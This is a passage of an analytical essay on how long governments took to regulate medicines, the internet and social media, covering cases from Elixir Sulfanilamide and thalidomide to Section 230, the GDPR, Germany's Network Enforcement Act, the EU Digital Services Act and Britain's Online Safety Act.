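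Physicians in Tulsa reported the first deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and its laboratory identified the poison. The FDA heard on 14 October from a doctor in New York. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back without mentioning the danger, so the FDA made it send stronger ones. The agency then put almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, and they went through thousands of order slips. One salesman in Texas gave them the information only after state authorities had jailed him. A woman in East St. Louis said she had destroyed her bottle, but an inspector found it unbroken in the alley where she had thrown it.

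The FDA recovered 234 gallons and a pint of the 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide that Massengill had made. Patients had drunk the other six gallons or so. Estimates of the death toll vary. Cavers, writing the following year, gave a range from 73 to more than 90, while the FDA now gives 107. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives 105, of whom 71 were adults.

The legal ground for the recall was that the product was misbranded, because "elixir" meant a solution in alcohol and it contained none. The FDA made 25 seizures on that basis, but it would have had no authority to act if Massengill had called the product a "solution". Watkins killed himself. The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, regretted the deaths but added, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." The company paid a fine of $26,000, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred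 Deaths*.

Cavers, who had worked for the reform bill, doubted the common view that Congress's delay in passing it caused the deaths. He wrote that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions, because none of them would have made Massengill show its evidence before selling the elixir. An earlier law would have given the FDA a proper reason to seize the elixir, but the FDA seized it anyway.

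The deaths affected the bill's content more than its timing. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman each introduced a measure to control new drugs before sale, and the House added Chapman's to the main bill. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, less than nine months after the first reports from Tulsa. The FDA's historians credit a public outcry for the Act's passage, but Cavers remembered much less public interest. Five months after the Act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

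### How premarket approval worked

Premarket approval means that a company may not sell a product until an authority has reviewed it. Under the 1938 Act, the procedure for a new drug had five steps:

1. The company filed an application with its safety test reports, the drug's ingredients and composition, its manufacturing methods, samples if the government asked for them, and the proposed label.
2. Officials checked whether the tests were adequate and showed that the drug was safe, and whether the factory could keep its quality constant.
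3. If officials did nothing, the company could start selling after 60 days. They could extend this to 180 days if they needed more time.
4. If they wanted to refuse, they had to hold a hearing, and the company could appeal to a federal court.
5. If new evidence later showed that the drug was unsafe, they could suspend the approval.

The second step put the burden of proof on the company. Under the 1906 Act the government had to find a fault in a product already on sale, but now it could refuse a drug because the evidence was inadequate. The third step favoured the company, which could sell its drug if the government did not respond. Copeland's stricter original measure would have made a company wait for an official finding that its drug was "not unsafe".

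The Act had large exemptions. Drugs already on sale under the 1906 Act did not need approval for their existing uses. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, with almost no oversight. The Act required approved drugs to be safe but did not require them to work.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 as a safer sedative than barbiturates. People could buy it without a prescription, and many women took it for morning sickness. The drug damaged the limbs, eyes, ears and internal organs of about 5,000 West German children and at least 10,000 worldwide before sales in Germany stopped in 1961. These figures come from *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, a history of a later German drug scandal.

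The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency. It was only her second application, and her supervisors gave it to her because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). As a student in 1937 she had worked in the laboratory that tested Elixir Sulfanilamide on animals.

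Kelsey turned the application down because the clinical evidence consisted largely of testimonials from doctors. She did not yet know of any harm. Then the *British Medical Journal* published reports of painful nerve inflammation in patients, and she began to wonder what the drug might do to a fetus. Richardson-Merrell kept pressing her to approve the drug. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following spring.

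The 1938 rule kept thalidomide off the American market before anyone knew what was wrong with it, because the company had to supply good evidence that the drug was safe and could not. If American children had been harmed at the West German rate, there would have been about 16,000 victims. That figure is probably too high, since American patients would have needed a prescription, but it gives an idea of how much harm the refusal prevented.

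Keeping thalidomide off the American market was also partly luck. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* reports that many FDA reviewers worked part-time and sympathised with the industry, and that Kelsey recalled at least one drug reaching the market because the 60 days had run out. The article also describes the harm that the law failed to prevent. Under the exemption for testing, Richardson-Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, more than 600 of them pregnant. Seventeen American children were born with deformities.

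### Proof that a drug works, 1962

Congress again had a bill under consideration when thalidomide's harms became known. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had held hearings for several years on the drug industry, largely about its prices. In October 1962 Congress passed a different kind of law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which left prices out.

Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. According to *Part III* of the FDA's history, the law also required informed consent from patients in drug trials, gave the FDA more control over those trials, set manufacturing standards, and moved the regulation of prescription drug advertising to the agency. Drugs were no longer cleared automatically when the FDA did not object.

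The effectiveness rule had little to do with the thalidomide case, because the drug worked as a sedative. The rules on trials were much more relevant, since the American victims were harmed in what the company called research.

Today's procedure follows from these two laws. A company tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. It usually runs three phases of trials, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. Then it submits the results, and it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

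### The slower response in Europe

The countries that thalidomide hurt most took longer to act. West Germany's 1961 medicines law only required manufacturers to enter their products on a list. In January 1965, the European Economic Community issued a directive telling its members, including West Germany, to require approval before sale. West Germany did not introduce a duty to prove quality, safety and efficacy until 1976, and companies had until 1990 to meet it for drugs already on sale, according to *60 years of Cimicifuga racemosa medicinal products*, a history of research on a herbal remedy.

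Britain began with a voluntary scheme, under which a Committee on the Safety of Drugs assessed new medicines from 1963. The Medicines Act 1968 made licences compulsory, but it took effect only in 1971, ten years after doctors discovered the birth defects. Even then it applied only to new drugs. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes how thousands of older products stayed in use while a committee reviewed them between 1975 and 1990.

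The United States had 17 known cases and passed its law in eleven months. It was amending a review system that had existed since 1938, whereas West Germany had to build one.

### Did premarket approval do more good than harm?

The 1962 law made the FDA review every drug approved since 1938, which was a good test of the older safety-only rule. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, which divided 180 specialists into 30 panels to judge more than 3,400 drugs. The panels submitted their final report, the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study*, in 1969. By 1984 the FDA had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as not effective, with the rest undecided.

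So about three in ten had failed. A rating of "not effective" meant that nobody had produced adequate evidence that the drug worked, which is a weaker finding than proof that it did nothing. The panel on heart and circulation drugs found no well-designed controlled trials at all in several categories. Doctors had nevertheless been prescribing these products for years, and some stayed on sale for two decades after Congress decided that drugs must work.

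The best-known case against the 1962 law is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He used figures from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted how many new drugs companies would introduce each year, mainly from the size of the prescription market. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards, while the model predicted almost no fall. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law. He also found little sign that the drugs approved after the law were any better, and he estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

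The number of new drugs did fall, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the law caused all of the decline. Thalidomide must have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever Congress did, and the number of new drugs had begun to drop a few years before 1962. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had no compulsory licensing in the 1960s. The output of drug research fell in both countries but fell further in the United States, which suggests the law caused some of the decline.

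Peltzman also judged how good drugs were partly by their sales. The efficacy review casts doubt on that method, because many drugs with poor evidence had sold well. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success alone did not prove a drug safe and effective.

Grabowski and Vernon surveyed the research in 1983 and concluded that the evidence did not generally support the view that the missing drugs were mostly useless. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a text strongly critical of the FDA, quotes their finding and adds that getting approval costs the same however few people need a drug, so companies first give up the drugs with the fewest patients. Congress accepted at least part of this argument when it passed the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 to encourage treatments for rare diseases.

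A related complaint is the "drug lag", the idea that Americans got new medicines later than people in other countries. In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many drugs reached British patients first. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and Britain withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell was right about the lag, and other drugs in the same family did save lives, but the delay protected Americans from practolol's side effects.

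Part of the British advantage may have come from a different method of regulation. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of rare-disease policy, Americans in the debate praised Britain for monitoring drugs more closely after they went on sale and for being more flexible about proof of efficacy.

The FDA has since become much faster. From 1992 companies paid fees that financed its reviews, and Congress and the agency created several quicker routes to approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the new drugs approved between 1980 and 2022 used at least one special designation or expedited route. But *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues, from cases including a disputed Alzheimer's drug, that the FDA cannot be trusted to act when later evidence counts against a drug it has approved.

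*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* rejects the whole approach, calling the 1938 and 1962 laws "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It blames them for tying drug development to animal tests, which would have missed the danger of thalidomide because the drug does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. That is a fair criticism of animal testing, but Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide mainly because the evidence from human patients was poor.

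None of these studies settles whether the gains outweigh the losses. The case for requiring evidence of safety looks strong to me, but the 1962 effectiveness rule is a closer call. The review of older drugs shows that the market did not remove products that lacked good evidence that they worked. But the rule also deprived patients of some useful medicines, and nobody has a reliable count of the people who died waiting for drugs to be approved.

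### The six dates

For the United States, the dates are as follows.

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Before 1776 | Colonists bought patent medicines from Britain |
| Mass use | By the late 1800s | Patent medicines were common in homes, but no reliable figure exists |
| First widely reported serious harm | 1901 | Contaminated antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis |
| First soft law | 1820 | US Pharmacopeia |
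| First user rule | 1914 | Federal law required prescriptions for stronger narcotics |
| First maker rule | 1902 | Licensing of vaccine and antitoxin makers |

The lag from first sale to regulation is more than 125 years, but this figure means very little because "medicine" covers thousands of products, the oldest of which predate the country. The date of first harm is also doubtful. Opium-based syrups had been killing babies for decades before 1901, but no single event had forced officials to respond.

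Individual products give better measures of the delay. Antitoxin makers came under federal rules about seven years after American production began and less than a year after the St. Louis deaths. For ordinary drugs, the more useful measure is the 32 years between the 1906 Act, which required truthful labels, and the 1938 Act, which required companies to test their drugs.

Medicines were also regulated in the opposite order from cars. The rules for makers came first, and a general federal rule requiring prescriptions for certain drugs followed in 1951. For any new drug that has come on the market since 1938, the regulatory lag is zero.

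## How long did it take to regulate the internet?

Congress passed its first laws on computer networks about three years before the American public could buy internet access. In a 1996 statute, it chose to leave most internet companies alone, and the White House made a similar decision in a 1997 policy paper. Congress never adopted such a policy for carmakers, so nobody had to defend the lack of a car safety rule before 1966.

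Counting the years before regulation treats both overlooking a problem and choosing not to regulate it as delay. A government that overlooked a problem may act once a disaster draws attention to it. But if a government chose to hold back, people who want new rules have to answer the reasons it gave and, if the choice is in a statute, get the statute changed.

The internet is a collection of networks that exchange data under shared technical standards. It has no manufacturer, so the closest equivalent is the companies that run services on it, such as access providers, email services, websites and apps.

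### The laws of 1986

In October 1986 Congress passed two laws that still apply to the internet. One of them, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, set rules for users. It widened a narrow 1984 law and made it a federal crime to break into certain computers, including those of banks and the government.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. A jury convicted him in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. But the Act did not require software suppliers to fix the flaws the program had exploited, or operators to secure their computers.

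The Electronic Communications Privacy Act extended the law on telephone wiretaps to electronic messages. It also barred companies that offered email to the public from disclosing their customers' messages, with some exceptions. Because this was a binding duty on companies, it could be considered the first maker rule. But it covered only the secrecy of messages, no agency supervised the companies, and enforcement depended mostly on customers suing.

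### Section 230

In the 1990s, American courts had to decide whether online services were liable for what people posted on them. In 1991 a federal judge in New York compared CompuServe, which did not screen its forums, to a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or should know what is in it. In 1995 a New York state court treated a rival service, Prodigy, as a publisher because it screened messages and advertised that it did. Under these rulings, a service that screened messages faced more legal risk than one that did not.

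Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Act, which became law on 8 February 1996. The text is in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, and it has four main parts:

- Courts may not treat an online service, or one of its users, as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.
- A service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".
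- States can enforce laws that are consistent with the section, but nobody can bring a claim under a state law that conflicts with it.
- The protection does not apply to federal crimes, intellectual property, communications privacy or, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking.

The protection covers only other people's content. A company that helps to create a post, even in part, can be sued over it.

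### The case of Kenneth Zeran

The first major test of the law began with a hoax on America Online (AOL). On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone used an AOL bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The person told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran ran a business from that number, so he could not change it.

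Zeran called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post but refused to print a retraction. More posts appeared over the next four days. By 30 April Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. The next day an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the advertisement on air and urged listeners to call, and death threats followed. The calls did not fall to fifteen a day until mid-May, after a newspaper had exposed the hoax and the radio station had apologised.

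Zeran could not identify the poster, so he sued AOL for taking too long to remove the messages and failing to screen out new ones. He argued that Section 230 protected AOL as a publisher but left it liable as a distributor, like a bookshop that has been told about a defamatory book. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). The court considered distributors a type of publisher, so the protection covered both. It also thought that liability after a complaint would create an "impossible burden", since a service would have to investigate every complaint quickly and would find it safer to delete whatever anyone objected to. Zeran lost even though the hoax happened before Section 230 existed, because he sued AOL after it became law.

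The ruling made the protection much broader than necessary. An essay on FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* page argues that Congress wanted to encourage services to screen content, and that the judges went beyond the law's text and history by adding a general aim of promoting free speech. The criticism has some merit, because a service that ignores complaints gets the same protection as one that acts on them. But Congress praised the internet as a forum for political debate in the statute's findings, so the court did not invent the free speech aim.

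### The decision not to regulate

Congress also wrote in the statute that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation", and made it US policy to keep the internet market free of federal and state regulation.

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which applied the same idea to online business. Officials wrote that the private sector should lead and that governments should prefer industry self-regulation wherever appropriate. They gave the pacing problem as a reason for restraint, predicting that rules for such a fast-changing technology would probably be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". President Bill Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). Ira Magaziner, the adviser who led the work, described the framework as a commitment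 by government not to act, according to a law firm's report, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

The framework had exceptions. Officials accepted that the government should protect consumers against fraud, and they warned companies collecting data from children to fix the problem promptly or face possible government action. They relied on voluntary rules to protect adults' privacy, and federal surveys of website privacy policies would soon test those rules.

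### The laws of 1998

Congress acted on the warning about children within sixteen months. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, signed on 21 October 1998, required websites aimed at children under 13 to post a privacy notice and get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing it in April 2000. It was the first American maker rule written for companies on the internet.

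The same package of legislation added a small requirement to Section 230 that services tell new customers that parental control software was available. It also included the similarly named Child Online Protection Act, which threatened commercial websites with fines and prison if they let minors see harmful material. Courts blocked that law, and it never took effect. The Supreme Court had already struck down the 1996 ban on sending indecent material to minors online. Some rules are therefore missing because courts stopped laws that Congress had passed, on free speech grounds.

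The Digital Millennium Copyright Act followed a week later. It protected companies that host users' material from copyright claims, but only if they removed the material promptly after a valid complaint from the owner. Congress gave copyright owners much the same remedy Zeran had wanted for defamation.

### Did Section 230 help or hurt?

Supporters of Section 230 argue that the internet Americans use could not have grown without it. *Section 230* (2025), a leaflet from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credits Congress with protecting the services that carry users' speech, from email to Yelp, Etsy and Reddit. A small review site could hardly survive if every business with a bad review could sue it.

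Experience with the copyright law weakens the claim that such broad protection was necessary. Hosts have had to handle copyright complaints since 1998, and the industry still grew very quickly. But people have also used copyright complaints to remove lawful material, as the Zeran court had feared. The evidence from Europe is also mixed. Under a European Union (EU) directive of 2000, hosts lose their protection if they know about illegal content and leave it up. The largest platforms grew up in the United States, but American companies also had much more investment, so the difference cannot all be due to Section 230.

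Critics point to people like Zeran, who suffer serious harm and have nobody to sue. Section 230 also made later rules harder to pass. State governments wrote the first American rules for cars, but they cannot make online services liable for users' posts in ways that conflict with Section 230. Courts cannot work out a standard of care case by case either, because they have to dismiss such claims. That leaves Congress, which made its first major exception only in 2018, for websites that facilitate sex trafficking.

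Further changes have stalled partly because the two parties want opposite things. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Democrats wanted services to remove more harmful content, while Republicans wanted them to remove less content. Senator Warner's office has published a rewrite of the section that would end protection for content a service was paid to carry.

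Section 230 does not explain every gap, though. It did not stop Congress from passing the children's privacy law two years later, and it would not stop a law on adults' privacy or software security.

### Europe's privacy laws

The European Union began regulating before most Europeans were online. Its Data Protection Directive of October 1995 covered any organisation that handled personal data, including websites, and gave member countries three years to write it into national law. It also required each country to have an independent authority to supervise the rules. Europe's first general maker rule for internet companies dates from the 1990s, although people often date it to 2018.

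Companies could often ignore the early rules. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of the evidence, notes that authorities enforced some of the older laws so little that breaking them was a viable strategy.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive. The European Parliament approved it on 14 April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018. A regulation binds companies directly, without national versions. The GDPR made several important changes:

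- A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest".
- People can see, correct, delete and move their data.
- Companies must report a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours.
- Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.
- Foreign companies must comply when they serve people in the EU.

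Reports of data breaches to the British regulator quadrupled within months, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), presumably because companies now had to report them. Enforcement was slower. Johnson counts 1,279 published fines by September 2022, totalling €2 billion, but most were for €10,000 or less. Regulators repeatedly criticised the online tracking industry but did not fine it until the end of 2020.

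### What the GDPR changed

Researchers usually measure the GDPR's effects by comparing companies or users it covers with others it does not, before and after May 2018. It is hard to find a group that the law did not affect, because many foreign companies had to comply to serve Europeans, and some applied the rules to all their customers. This makes the measured effect too small.

The law was mainly meant to protect privacy, and its results there are modest. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) followed 294 website publishers from May 2017 to December 2019. Trackers, software that collects data on visitors, became more common inside and outside the EU, but they grew less on sites under the GDPR. The law reduced the number of trackers by about four per publisher, or 14.79 per cent, compared with the control group.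 It had little effect on advertising trackers.

Several earlier studies in Johnson's review found that websites cut back on outside technology suppliers in May 2018 but returned to their old levels within months. Tracking was growing everywhere, so the law may still have slowed its growth. The effect on phones was smaller still. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in tracking by outside companies. The clearest gain in Johnson's review is in data storage. In the law's second year, EU companies using Microsoft's cloud service stored 26 per cent less data than if they had followed the American trend.

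The most alarming claim of harm concerns apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019, and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2 per cent. But it compared the store before and after the law, without a control group. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) replied that Google had been removing old and low-quality apps at the same time. The decline began nearly two months before the GDPR applied, when more than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, and Apple's store had no similar collapse.

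The reply is convincing about the size of the effect, but one in seven of the 650 German developers surveyed by Janßen and colleagues had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements. The law probably led developers to withdraw some apps, but far fewer than a third.

The evidence on investment is stronger. Economists compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019 and found that monthly deals in EU companies fell by 26.1 per cent relative to American ones (INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021). This may overstate the loss, because investors who avoided Europe could have put the money into American companies instead, widening the gap.

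A follow-up study of 97,717 deals, summarised in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), found that the fall came from American investors. They led 21 per cent fewer EU deals relative to US deals, while deals by EU investors showed no significant decline. The decline among American investors eased over time.

Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior*, estimated that the GDPR reduced weekly visits to 6,387 popular websites in 13 countries by 4.88 per cent after three months and 10.02 per cent after eighteen. The smallest tenth of sites lost 21.49 per cent and the largest tenth 9.04 per cent, although about a quarter of all sites gained visits. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, found that recorded page views and revenue fell 12 per cent at 1,084 companies,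 partly because some users refused to be recorded.

These studies measure costs much better than benefits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that lost profits appear in company accounts but gains in privacy do not. Johnson reports one of the few estimates of the benefit, from a survey of Polish students taken before the law applied. Their answers implied that four of the new rights were worth about €6.50 a month per person. That would be a large sum across the EU, but the students were answering a hypothetical question, so the evidence is weak. On the existing figures, the GDPR had real costs, especially for small companies, and reduced data collection less than its drafters had hoped.

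### Where rules were still missing in 2026

In late 2026, the largest gaps in internet regulation were in the United States, leaving aside newer rules for social media platforms. Congress still appears to have passed no general privacy law for adults. A bipartisan bill stalled in 2024 when a House committee cancelled a session on it. Lynch and Dubé welcomed the cancellation as a chance to reconsider the bill's costs in *A bipartisan data-privacy law could backfire on small businesses*. California and a number of other states have their own laws, and the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. Many of the state laws let companies track people until they object. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) links this opt-out approach to the much heavier tracking on American sites.

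There is also no general federal rule requiring companies that sell ordinary software to make it secure, and their licence agreements usually push the risk on to customers. The EU adopted such a rule in its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, but the main security requirements apply only from December 2027, 39 years after the Morris program spread through flaws in other people's software.

### The six dates

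For the United States, the dates are as follows.

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1989 | The World, a Massachusetts company, sold dial-up access to the public |
| Mass use | 1998 | About a quarter of households had internet access at home |
| First widely reported serious harm | 1988 | The Morris program disabled thousands of computers |
| First soft law | 1989 | A statement on ethics from the Internet Activities Board, a group of engineers who oversaw technical standards |
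| First user rule | 1986 | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, leaving aside the narrower law of 1984 |
| First maker rule | 1998 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act |

The American regulatory lag was nine years from first sale, ten from the first serious harm and about zero from mass use, if we count a law that protects only children under 13. For adults' privacy and for software security, the lag had reached at least 37 years from first sale by late 2026 and was still growing. EU countries had to put a rule covering everyone's personal data into national law by October 1998, the month Congress passed the children's law.

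## How long did it take to regulate social media?

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004, and by 2008 about a quarter of American adults used a social network. Australia was the first Western country to put a safety duty on these companies, in a narrow 2015 law. Broader laws followed in Germany in 2017, the European Union in 2022 and Britain in 2023. In the United States, where most of the largest platforms have their headquarters, Congress did not pass such a law until 2025, and that law covers only intimate images published without consent.

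### The first death and the first promises

In October 2006 Megan Meier, a thirteen-year-old in Missouri, killed herself after a boy she had befriended on MySpace, then the most popular social network, turned on her. The boy's account was fake, and a neighbour whose daughter had once been Megan's friend had helped to run it. When the press reported the story in November 2007, local prosecutors could find no state law that the neighbour had broken. Federal prosecutors charged the neighbour under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 law against computer break-ins, arguing that a false profile breached MySpace's terms of service. A jury convicted the neighbour of minor offences, but the judge threw out the verdict in 2009.

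Officials first looked for rules that bound users, as they had with cars. In 2008 Missouri extended its harassment law to electronic messages, and many other states passed laws against cyberbullying. Officials required only promises from MySpace, which agreed in January 2008 with the attorneys general of 49 states to tighten privacy settings for younger users and set up a task force on checking ages. The task force reported a year later that no single technology solved the problem.

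South Korea took a stronger approach in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify their users' identities to discourage anonymous abuse. YouTube turned off uploads and comments on its Korean site rather than comply. In 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down because it restricted speech and had not clearly reduced abuse.

### Why the harm was hard to act on

When Elixir Sulfanilamide killed patients in 1937, inspectors could collect the bottles and chemists could test them. A social media feed is harder to investigate because it differs for every user and only the company has a full record of it. Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared 16,300 Instagram posts, about 2,100 of which concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. Her family waited nearly five years for the inquest to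 finish, partly because Meta, which owns Instagram, was slow to hand over her data. The coroner found that such posts had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

The companies also had research that outsiders lacked. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal slides. According to one, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 project in which people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta stopped the project and says its method was flawed.

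Much of the worrying material is also legal. A post about self-harm may hurt one reader and comfort another. A rule against such posts would restrict speech, which American courts rarely allow. Section 230 also shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users write.

American politics was another obstacle to regulation. In 2015, 74 per cent of Democrats and 72 per cent of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, according to CSIS, which treats the 2016 election as the turning point. Both parties liked the companies, so for a decade neither saw much reason to regulate them. By 2018, 64 per cent of Republicans believed that platforms favoured liberal views, and once both parties saw a reason to regulate, they wanted opposite rules.

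### Germany, 2017

Germany avoided the argument about lawful posts by starting with posts that were already crimes. Parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act in June 2017, after companies' voluntary promises had disappointed ministers. The law applied to commercial social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany, and it covered about twenty existing offences, such as incitement to hatred. Networks had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and other illegal posts usually within seven days. The Federal Office of Justice could fine a company up to €50 million, but only for systematic failures.

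Human Rights Watch and other critics warned that companies would delete lawful posts, because the law punished them for leaving illegal posts up but not for taking legal ones down. Within days of the law taking full effect in January 2018, Twitter blocked a satirical magazine's account over a joke. Facebook's complaint form was hard to find, so it reported complaints about only 1,704 posts under the law in six months, while Twitter and YouTube each reported more than 200,000. The Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for an incomplete report.

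The economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz later found that, once the German law applied, anti-refugee hate crimes fell slightly more in places where the far right had a larger Facebook following. The EU's law replaced most of the German law in 2024.

### The EU Digital Services Act, 2022

The Digital Services Act sets two levels of duties. All but the smallest online platforms must let people report illegal content, explain why they removed a post, and handle complaints, mostly under the supervision of national authorities. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must also assess each year the serious risks their services create, including risks to children and to mental health, and reduce them. The European Commission alone enforces these extra duties and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide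 annual turnover, according to *The Commission takes the lead*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

By 6 November 2026, the European Commission had fined three companies, according to its own list: AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. X, formerly Twitter, was the only social network, as AliExpress and Temu are shopping sites. The Commission fined X in December 2025, two years after opening the case and three years after the law passed. The fine was for misleading blue checkmarks and poor transparency, not for harmful posts.

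The Commission has built larger cases against Meta and TikTok, but they had only reached preliminary findings, which set out the charges and let the company reply:

- In July 2026 it objected to features of Instagram and Facebook that it says encourage addictive use, as Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reported.
- In November it objected to TikTok's "For You" feed, which it says can keep showing a user videos about sadness or self-harm. Officials called this their first direct challenge to a feed built on engagement, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.
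- On 3 December it objected to scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had described the risk in four annual assessments while it stayed much the same, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had opened the case in April 2024.

Officials have achieved more through negotiation. On 30 November 2026 they made binding Meta's promise to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). The quickest result came in 2024, when TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case on 22 April, and by 5 August TikTok had agreed to withdraw the rewards permanently. The law requires a platform to assess risks before it introduces such a feature, and a feature a few weeks old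 is easier to give up than the "For You" feed, which had been running for years.

Politics has slowed enforcement too. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first fine, attributes the delays to the law's complexity and to tensions with Washington over trade and the war in Ukraine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have its fine annulled (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

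The law faced another test in late 2025 and early 2026, when users asked Grok, X's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, counts at least 23,000 sexual images of children and asks whether Europe needs new rules or only needs to enforce existing ones. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 but had announced no findings by early November. The material was plainly illegal, so doubt about harm cannot explain the wait.

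### Britain's Online Safety Act, 2023

Britain's Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, four and a half years after the government's first detailed proposal. It covers services of any size that let people in Britain share content or search for it. They must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Services that children use must also keep them from seeing pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, using reliable age checks where necessary. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to block a service.

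Ofcom had to write codes of practice before it could enforce much of this. The duties on illegal content began in March 2025 and those to protect children in July 2025, nearly eight years after Molly Russell's death. One of Ofcom's first fines was £20,000, against the message board 4chan for ignoring requests for information. By June 2026 ministers planned a stricter rule barring under-16s from apps such as Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026).

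### Australia's minimum age

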